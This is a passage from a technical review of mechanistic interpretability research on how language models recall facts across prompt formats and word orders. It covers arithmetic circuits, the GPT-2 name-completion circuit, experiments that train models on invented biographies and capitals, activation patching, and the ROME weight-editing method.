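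Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, and the Italian correlation, based on 13 models, was not statistically significant.

The third level is the individual problem. Within a given model and format, loading was higher on problems the model solved than on problems it failed. The relationship was significant in 12 of 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with moderate median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, about the same as the model's uncertainty over its next word (11.9%). Uncertainty explained far more than loading in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Loading matched or beat two probes the researchers had trained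 on digit problems to predict correctness, and it can be measured without correct answers.

Accuracy was close to zero at low loading. It rose as loading rose but became harder to predict, because a model could use the digit circuit and still get the sum wrong. This is expected if the circuit is necessary for the calculation, since the model also has to read the number words correctly and write the answer in words, and either step can fail.

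Gradient scores are approximations, so de Varda and colleagues also intervened directly. While the model read the swapped sum, they overwrote the digit circuit's units with their values from the original sum. This restored more of the preference for the original answer on problems that the model solved than on problems it got wrong. The correlation between restoration and solving the problem was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and larger than with random units.

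Two further checks on Llama-3.1-8B are relevant to trying this with facts. Loading correlated with English correctness at 0.38 when the researchers built the digit circuit from 1,600 problems that the model solved, but at −0.05 when they built it from 400 problems that the model got wrong. A circuit traced on failures apparently doesn't identify the working mechanism, which is one reason to trace only correct answers, as is common practice. When the researchers matched accuracy across formats, a circuit from any format predicted success in every other, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53, so the digit circuit seems to be special mainly because models are good at digits.

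### A circuit that worked where its explanation failed

Predicting success doesn't require knowing what the circuit computes, and de Varda and colleagues say they can't infer the computation from the units. A study of sentences about names gives the clearest example of the gap between identifying components and explaining them. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2023, researchers traced a circuit for this task and explained it as a procedure that finds the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left.

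Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this procedure can't work. The first variant adds "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, so both names occur twice and the procedure removes them both. The second adds a further sentence about Mary, who now occurs three times. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should answer "John". They measured how far the score for Mary exceeded the score for John, on 200 prompts of each kind:

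| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When the prompts repeated "Mary" as well as "John", the circuit still answered "Mary", and its preference for that name was stronger than the full model's. This happened because researchers test a circuit alone by replacing every signal outside it with an average value. The original circuit has only one route that carries information about a repeated name to the heads that detect repetition, and that route starts at the second "John". The test cuts the route from the repeated "Mary", so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, several of these heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names, which weakens the preference for "Mary".

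Nainani and colleagues then traced a new circuit on each variant. Both circuits reused all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, and each extra mention of Mary added ten connections. The new circuits reached 77% and 78% of the full model's score. The model and the new circuit for the first variant both did better when Mary's name came before John's, and one head in layer 2 tended to attend to whichever name came first.

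People use "transfer" to mean several things, and only some of them held here. All the components carried over. The original circuit's answers did too, but the circuit was no longer faithful, because it was far more confident than the model it was supposed to represent. The explanation also failed, because it predicted either no answer or the wrong one. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed either failure.

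The same could happen with facts. Someone might explain a circuit for "The capital of France is" by saying that the MLP layers narrow the state of "France" to its capital because the model has already read "capital". The circuit's heads might also work well on "France's capital is", where that explanation fails because the causal mask prevents the state of "France" from depending on the later word "capital". Similarly, a cloze circuit might have no connection that carries a false answer from earlier in the prompt. On the contradicted iPhone question, it might then answer "Apple" more reliably than the full model, but only because the test removed the false answer's influence.

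### Edges shared across prompts

A score that rewards matching the model, instead of getting the right answer, catches this kind of overshoot. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose one for circuits that explain a single prompt:

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{contrast})}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Here $m(\text{contrast})$ is the full model's score on the contrasting prompt. The measure is 1 when the circuit matches the model and falls when the circuit scores higher or lower than the model. If $m(\text{contrast})$ were zero in the study of names, the original circuit would get about 0.90 on the original prompts, 0.71 when Mary occurs twice and 0 when Mary occurs three times. Ordinary faithfulness is above 1 in the last two cases, which could be mistaken for an excellent result.

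Wu and Barez also asked how much circuits for one task vary from prompt to prompt. They used the same task of completing a sentence with a name, in GPT-2 small, and kept 500 of the model's 32,491 edges for each circuit. For one randomly chosen prompt, they compared seven circuits: one traced on the prompt itself, five on what they call its paraphrases, and one on the average of 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, while seven random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one traced on the prompt itself.

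Those "paraphrases" are prompts from the same dataset with different words filled in, so the result covers variation within one task, not rewording. It is still another reason not to conclude from low overlap that the model computes differently, because scores from a single prompt are noisy. Wu and Barez found that a circuit traced on one prompt could fail to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, while circuits traced on other prompts succeeded.

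In another part of their work, Wu and Barez tested genuine rewordings of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and international law. They had GPT-4o reword each question nine ways and traced a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each of the ten versions. They then tested all ten circuits on the original wording and kept the best. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total, the best circuit scored about 0.6 on average. Circuits traced only on the original question needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

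A circuit traced on one wording of a question can explain the model's answer to another, at least when the researcher can choose the best of ten circuits. Choosing the best inflates the score, but it does not account for all of the gain, because the best of ten random circuits of the same size scored only about 0.2. Adding random noise to the original question's scores and choosing the best result also helped, though less. Rewording may therefore help partly by giving more chances to find a good circuit, and only partly by providing information about what the wordings have in common. All the versions kept the same four options and asked for a letter, so they did not test the step that most distinguishes a question from a statement.

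### How far arithmetic can stand in for facts

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that traced a circuit on one word order or format of a factual query and tested it on another. This gap is odd, because the methods exist and the prompts are easy to write. For now, the arithmetic results are the closest evidence, but they are less relevant to recall than the shared idea of a "format" suggests.

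The arithmetic formats differ in notation and language. "Forty-four plus twenty-two equals" is an unfinished statement like "44 + 22 =", with the numbers and the operation in the same order. De Varda and colleagues mention a question, "what is the sum of two and five?", in their introduction but did not test one. Their results therefore don't cover the change in word order or the change to a question between "France's capital is" and "Q: What is the capital of France? A:".

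The same procedure works for adding any pair of numbers, so averaging scores over 2,000 sums picks out the units that carry it out. Facts have less in common, because the circuits for France's and Japan's capitals may share the components that handle "capital", but what the model has stored about France doesn't help with Japan. Averaging over countries would tend to drop the stored facts and keep the components that read the relation and write the answer. How strongly a prompt uses such a circuit might therefore predict whether the model understood the request, but not whether it had the fact.

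Scoring only MLP units at the last position also matters more for facts, because it leaves out the subject's token, where the model builds up facts according to the three-step account, and the attention heads that read from that token. A test on facts would need to include attention heads and treat the subject and relation positions separately.

The accuracy gap also differs in size. Median accuracy fell by 51 points between digits and English words, which left a large drop for the circuits to predict. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording factual questions mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, so a study of facts would have to look at individual facts that a model gets right in one format and wrong in another.

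Feldhus and colleagues found that when Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed served both the numerical rating and the yes-or-no label, 9 served only the rating and 5 only the label. Factual recall could plausibly have a similar structure, with shared components followed by separate ones for statements and questions, but the components shared in this grading task are probably not the ones that recall facts. In four of the five models studied, disabling them hurt performance on general knowledge tests no more than disabling a random set of the same size.

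The arithmetic finding most likely to hold for facts is that a low loading on a particular question is better evidence of failure than a high loading is of success. If a question doesn't engage the components that recall a fact in a statement, the model has to reach the answer another way, such as by guessing from the name. If it does engage them, the model can still fail to fetch the right attribute or lose it to a competing word, as GPT-2 small did with the 1,403 prompts that yielded neither answer.

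## Facts taught or edited in one phrasing and asked for in another

Web text states that Paris is the capital of France in many wordings, and nobody can list all the ones a model was trained on. If the model recalls a fact from a statement but not from a question, the two prompts may engage different internal steps, or the training text may have contained few questions of that kind. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by inventing facts, teaching them to a model in one form and asking for them in another. Editing gives similar control, because a researcher who changes one fact in a model's weights knows which prompt was used for the edit. In the experiments below, the model always has to produce the attribute from the subject, as it did in training, so the reversal curse doesn't apply.

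### Biographies first, questions later

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, with one sentence for each of six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. One biography begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, so the models couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. The training data also included questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the models on questions about the other half.

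Accuracy depended on when the questions arrived and on how varied the biographies were:

| Biographies of each person | When the questions came | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | Mixed in with the biographies | 86.6% |
| One, sentences in a fixed order | Afterwards | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in a fixed order | Afterwards | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in random orders | Afterwards | 70% |
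| Five, reworded and in random orders | Afterwards | 96.6% |

The model that scored 9.7% could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly and answer the questions it had trained on. Larger models and more passes through the data didn't help. The original model did best on birth dates, at 33%, which came straight after the name in every biography.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's last layer at six points in the biography, each just before one of the attributes. With one fixed biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer was only about 2% until the token right before the employer, where it reached nearly 100%. With five varied biographies, it was nearly 100% from the first point, before the text had stated any attribute. The model trained on fixed biographies had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the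 preceding text, such as the birth date and the university, so it could not recall the employer from a question that gave only the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li gave another probe only the person's name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. Because the input contains no relation, the state the probe reads must hold the attributes regardless of which one a question might ask for. This resembles subject enrichment, but the probe read the token just after the name, and training it also slightly adjusted the model's input embeddings.

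Every biography opens with the person, while a question such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" names the relation first. The success with varied biographies therefore shows that a model can learn a fact in one order and recall it in the other. But the questions differ from the biographies in format as well as order, so we can't tell from the 9.7% which difference caused the failure, or whether either did.

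Models without a causal mask can also fail to recall facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to fill in hidden words, with every token able to attend to every other. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on attributes made of several connected words, such as a city and its state. They suggest that the model learned to fill in "WA" from the neighbouring "Bellevue" instead of from the person's name.

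### Similar internal states for statements and questions

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen-3-4B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They invented 10,000 people with six attributes each. In two-stage training, the models trained on biographies of all these people and then on questions about half of them, while in mixed training they trained on the biographies and questions together.

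The short conference version of *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* gives accuracy on the held-out people for Llama, with the attributes in the order in which each biography stated them:

| Attribute | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
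| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

After two-stage training, accuracy is lower for attributes further from the name, which fits the earlier explanation. Blood type is probably an exception because there are only a few blood types to guess from. The two-stage average is well above the 9.7% from 2023, perhaps because these models had already been trained on many other facts in varied wordings before the experiment.

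Zhang and colleagues suspected that recall succeeds when a question leads the model to the same internal state as the original statement. They compared the two states just before the attribute, at layer 26 of Llama's 28. Recall usually failed when their similarity was below a threshold. For jobs, the similarity was above the threshold for 76% of people after mixed training but only 20% after two-stage training. They also trained a probe on the states that questions produce and applied it to the states that biographies produce. After two-stage training, the probe could recover many attributes from the biography's state that it couldn't recover from the question's state, so the model had stored those facts but the question didn't lead to them.

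Zhang and colleagues compared the states without changing them, so their claim of causal evidence is too strong. Their similarity score also uses only selected directions in the state, which they chose partly because the two states differed along them when recall failed and agreed when it succeeded. Some of the clean separation between success and failure therefore comes from how they chose the directions.

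They attribute the similar states to the training signal. Each training step nudges the model's states in the direction that would reduce its errors. Under mixed training, the nudges from a biography and from a question about the same person pointed in nearly the same direction for facts the model went on to recall, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1. Under two-stage training, the similarity stayed below 0.7 even after the questions began.

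One test in the conference version bears on word order. The researchers cut each biography down to one sentence giving the person's name and job, and compared it with the question. The person still came before the relation in the sentence, while the relation comes first in the question. The probe's accuracy on the two states now differed by less than 10 points. The researchers conclude that the length of the biography, not the order of subject and relation, caused the mismatch.

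That conclusion needs more support. A gap between two accuracies can also shrink because both are low, and the two-stage model answered only 19.1% of the questions about jobs correctly. The shortened biography removes the context that this model relied on. In a related test, a classifier that saw only the name and the relation reached 47.8% of the accuracy it had with the whole preceding text for the two-stage model, and 81.6% for the mixed model. The test of order covered only one attribute in one model.

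### One statement, eight requests

In these biography experiments, a question differs from a statement in its length, its order and its last words. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* reports an experiment with much shorter texts and finer control, mostly on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The facts were capitals of invented countries, and training had two stages:

1. **Learning how people ask.** One copy of the model read 1,000 capitals only as statements. Another copy read the same capitals in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B.", a question and answer, a short dialogue, and "Name the capital of A: B."
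2. **Learning new facts.** Both copies then read 1,000 different capitals, all as "The capital of X is Y." The text was identical for the two copies, and each fact appeared about eleven times.

The researchers then asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways. Apart from the training statement, neither copy had seen any of these request forms. The figures are the share of exact answers, averaged over eight training runs:

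| Request | Order | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | Relation first | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | Relation first | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | Relation first | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "The capital city of X is" | Relation first | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| "The capital of X:" | Relation first | 0.024 | 0.993 |
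| "- Capital of X:" | Relation first | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "X's capital is" | Subject first | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| "X capital:" | Subject first | 0.000 | 0.227 |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, as far as the researchers could measure. But the copy trained only on statements never answered the list form, "- Capital of X:", correctly, while the other was right 97.7% of the time. The first copy still scored 0.000 after training four times as long on the new facts, so weak memory wasn't the cause.

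The model's gain from earlier training in varied forms mostly did not depend on the facts themselves. Accuracy on the list form still reached 0.639 when the earlier training paired countries with the wrong capitals, and 0.900 when it covered currencies instead. Writing 1% of the new facts in varied forms raised accuracy to 0.122 on the facts that appeared only as statements, and writing 20% that way raised it to 0.744.

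Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar effect when they added a second group of invented people, each with several differently worded biographies, and trained the model on questions about that group only. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, which suggests that a model can learn from some facts how to retrieve others.

### Subject-first requests after relation-first training

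Varied earlier training fixed every relation-first request that had failed, but both subject-first requests still mostly failed. After learning "The capital of X is Y", the model completed "X's capital is" correctly only 3.9% of the time, or 16.5% with varied earlier training. All five forms in stage one put "capital" before the country, so the model had never trained on the other order with these facts.

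Word order may not be the cause, though. The researchers point out that the two subject-first requests share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any form from stage one. They also tested sixteen requests on the copy that had read only statements and sorted them by how many final words they shared with "The capital of X is":

| Shared final words | Average accuracy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | "- Capital of X:" (0.000) |
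| "is" | 0.02 | "For X, the capital is" (0.022), "X's capital city is" (0.002) |
| "X is" | 0.42 | "The capital in X is" (0.891), "The chief city in X is" (0.085) |
| "of X is" | 0.59 | "- Capital of X is" (0.948), "The main city of X is" (0.187) |
| "capital of X is" | 0.97 | "Indeed, the capital of X is" (0.995) |

Accuracy rises steadily with the length of the shared ending. Requests that used "main city" or "chief city" instead of "capital" did much worse than others with the same ending.

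In this set, every request whose ending shares only "is" with the training statement puts the country first, and every request that shares more puts "capital" or its substitute first. That is hard to avoid, because a request that starts with the country and ends in "capital is" can't also have the country right before "is". Low accuracy on "X's capital is" could therefore come from the order or from the unfamiliar ending. "The capital of X today is" would help to separate them, because it puts "capital" first but its ending shares only "is" with the training statement. If accuracy were also low on that request, the unfamiliar ending would be enough to explain the result.

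None of the training statements put the country first, so the results also don't show whether a model taught "X's capital is Y" would fail on "The capital of X is". The two orders may transfer differently because the causal mask lets the model's state at X reflect only X and the tokens before it. In "The capital of X is Y", that state can already reflect "The capital of", and training can tie the answer to it. In "X's capital is Y", training has to tie the answer to a more general state of X or to a later token. A general state might carry over to other requests more easily.

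### The state just before the answer

The researchers call the state of the final token the context state. To test its importance, they gave the copy trained on statements the list form, which it always failed, and replaced the context state in an early layer with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The opposite replacement, from the list form into the statement, cut accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

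Replacing the state of the country's token had no effect in any of the layers tested, which were the lowest seven of the model's 24. The model had already done the necessary processing at the country's token, and the failure came from the state that should have retrieved the answer.

At layer 4, patching in a context state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (0.951) as using one from the same country (0.963), and the model still gave the capital of the country in its own prompt. The patched state therefore didn't carry the answer, and the final token must have gotten the capital from elsewhere in the prompt after layer 4, most likely from the country's token. This fits the last step of the 2023 account, attribute extraction at the final token. Here, the relation came first in both prompts.

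Patching in a context state from "The currency of X is" restored the capital with 0.946 accuracy, but the model had learned only one fact about each country. If it had also known the currencies, that state might have made it more likely to answer with the currency. We therefore can't tell from the patch whether the country's token held a store of facts from which the final token chose, or just the capital.

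Much of the effect was due to one direction in the model's states. The researchers took the average difference between the context states of "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", prompts that don't mention capitals. Adding this difference to the context state raised accuracy on the list form from 0.000 to 0.921 and on "The capital of X:" from 0.024 to 0.983. The model had in effect tied the new facts to the state that follows "is", and a colon produced a different state.

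The last experiment shows that this tie forms while the model learns. During stage two, the model again read only statements, but the researchers shifted its context state at layer 4 towards the state that a list entry, key-value line or question would produce. Afterwards they stopped shifting and asked for the facts with "The capital of X:", whose own state they had not used:

| Shift during stage two | Pythia-410M, capitals | Pythia-410M, birth years | Pythia-1.4B, capitals | Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals |
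|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.482 |
| In a random direction | 0.100 | 0.445 | 0.332 | 0.722 |
| Towards other request forms | 0.943 | 0.983 | 0.904 | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores in the biography study, because the researchers changed the state and the later answers changed too. Both lines of work trace the difference between formats to the model's state just before the answer.

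The patches published for this experiment repair requests that end in a colon, rather than subject-first requests such as "X's capital is". Trying the same patch on a subject-first request would require only a new prompt. If it worked, the country's token would hold enough information even without "The capital of" before it, and the problem would again lie at the final token. If it failed, some of the needed information would be missing at the country's token.

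None of the eight test requests is a question, because one copy had practised questions. The requests ending in a colon are the nearest substitute. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the facts were mostly invented. Each fact appeared about eleven times in a single wording, whereas facts in natural text are worded in much more varied ways. Pretraining also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained only on statements in stage one, still got 60.3% of the list requests right, while Pythia-410M got none. The researchers add that the effect of practising request forms may be stronger or weaker in larger models, or after different pretraining or instruction tuning.

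### Writing a fact at the subject

Weight editing writes a fact directly into one layer without training. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. It relies on their finding that middle MLP layers matter most at the last token of the subject.

An MLP layer ends by multiplying an internal vector, the key, by a matrix $W$ to get its output, the value. To change France's capital to Lyon, say, ROME takes the key $k_*$ at the last subject token and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Lyon". It then changes $W$ so that the key produces the new value:

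$$\tilde{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\tilde{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, so that the edit changes the outputs for those keys as little as possible.

The edit takes effect when the model produces a key close to $k_*$. In "France's capital is" and "France's currency is", the causal mask stops "France" from attending to the words after it, so its key is identical in both prompts and the edited layer adds the same new value. Only later layers can keep "Lyon" out of the answer to the currency prompt. In "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is", the keys can differ, so the edit could in principle apply to one and not the other.

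If earlier words hardly change the model's internal state for "France", an edit made from a statement should also change the answer to "Q: What is the capital of France? A:". If the relation strongly narrows that state, the edit should work less well when the words before "France" change.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues tested ROME in three models on CounterFact. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 93% to 99% of reworded prompts. But for other facts about the same subject, the correct answer remained more probable than the inserted one in only 41% to 54% of cases. In their example, after an edit that makes GPT-2 XL output that Lionel Messi is a native speaker of Chinese, the model gives "Shanghai Shenhua" as the club he plays for.

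Both results suggest that the subject's state is much the same whatever the relation, as enrichment predicts. Messi's name opens both of those prompts, so the mask guarantees that its state is the same in both. In relation-first prompts, the mask allows the subject's state to vary with the relation, so edits might leak less. The published averages combine both word orders, so they can't show whether this happens. Splitting the leakage score by word order would be an easy test of whether the relation narrows the subject's state.

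The tests are also lenient, because an edit passes on a reworded prompt if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than either. Liu and colleagues ran edits from zsRE, a collection of questions, and report that their method was competitive there. Those edits are both made and tested with questions, so the results don't show whether a fact edited in as a statement can be recalled with a question.

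### When nothing comes before the subject

ROME has a more severe failure that depends on word order. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes "disabling edits", single edits that make a model collapse suddenly instead of degrading slowly as edits accumulate. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces such collapses to prompts whose first token is the edited subject.

The key at the first token differs from keys at other positions. Ordinary prompts show the same pattern, so editing isn't the cause. The edit formula divides by a number computed from the key, so an unusual key could make that number very small and the change to the weights far too large. The position embedding, which marks where a token stands, doesn't fully explain the difference, because giving the first token the second token's position embedding did not completely prevent the collapse.

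Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoided the collapse in these cases because their tokenizers insert a special token at the start, which puts the subject second. In a model without such a token, an edit made from "France's capital is" would be at risk if "France" is a single token, while one made from "The capital of France is" would not. The failure probably has the same source as the first-position bias in knockouts. It is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in either order, but it could distort a comparison, since a few collapsed models among the subject-first edits would make that order look much worse.

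### Writing a fact at the last words

Liu and colleagues proposed moving the edit to the last relation token, usually the final token of the prompt, where their own tracing had found the largest effect. They edit a middle-to-late layer, by which point the model has read both subject and relation, so the key can differ between a prompt about Messi's language and one about his club. But prompts that ask for the same relation about different people produce similar keys. To protect other subjects, they added a constraint that keeps the layer's output for such prompts close to its original value.

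| Model | Edit written at | Reworded prompts | Other facts, same subject | Same relation, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Last subject token (ROME) | 96.4% | 41.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Last relation token | 71.5% | 78.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-J | Last subject token (ROME) | 99.0% | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-J | Last relation token | 74.2% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Last subject token (ROME) | 93.4% | 53.6% | 77.4% |
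| Llama-2 7B | Last relation token | 74.6% | 83.1% | 72.3% |

Every figure is a success rate, so higher is better. Moving the edit protects the subject's other facts much better but lowers the edit's success rate on reworded prompts by 19 to 25 percentage points. This drop is expected from the request-form experiments, since rewording often changes a prompt's last words and therefore the model's state at the end of the prompt. The subject's name stays the same, which helps an edit written there survive.

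Edits at the subject carry over to most rewordings, while facts that Pythia-410M learned from a single statement often don't. One likely reason is that ROME edits facts for relations the model can already retrieve in many phrasings, so the edited value can be retrieved in those phrasings too. Pythia-410M had no such training on the invented countries. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by editing a fact into a model trained only on statements and then asking for it with a colon.

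Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, describes an extreme case of dependence on the last words. The study stores facts about individual users in an Engram model, a transformer with an added table of vectors. At certain layers, the model uses the last few tokens of the text, up to three in Li's version, to look up rows of this table, then adds the result to the current token's state. Storing a fact means changing the rows that a particular ending points to. Li reports that a fact written once carries over to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase ends in the same tokens. For example, "My favorite spice is" and "I love the spice" lead to different rows.

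This limit follows from the design of the table, so it isn't evidence about how ordinary transformers store facts. The table's key consists only of recent words. With the tokens split as in the earlier examples, "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" both end in "of France is", so the lookup would ignore the relation. "France's capital is" and "Japan's capital is" both end in "'s capital is", so the lookup would ignore the subject. Only a gate that controls how much of the row's content enters the state could then distinguish the requests.

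Li addresses this by writing the fact again for every phrasing a user might choose. On 16 facts with four rewordings each, this method produced the right first word 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 75.0% for systems that searched a store of written facts and put the results in the prompt.
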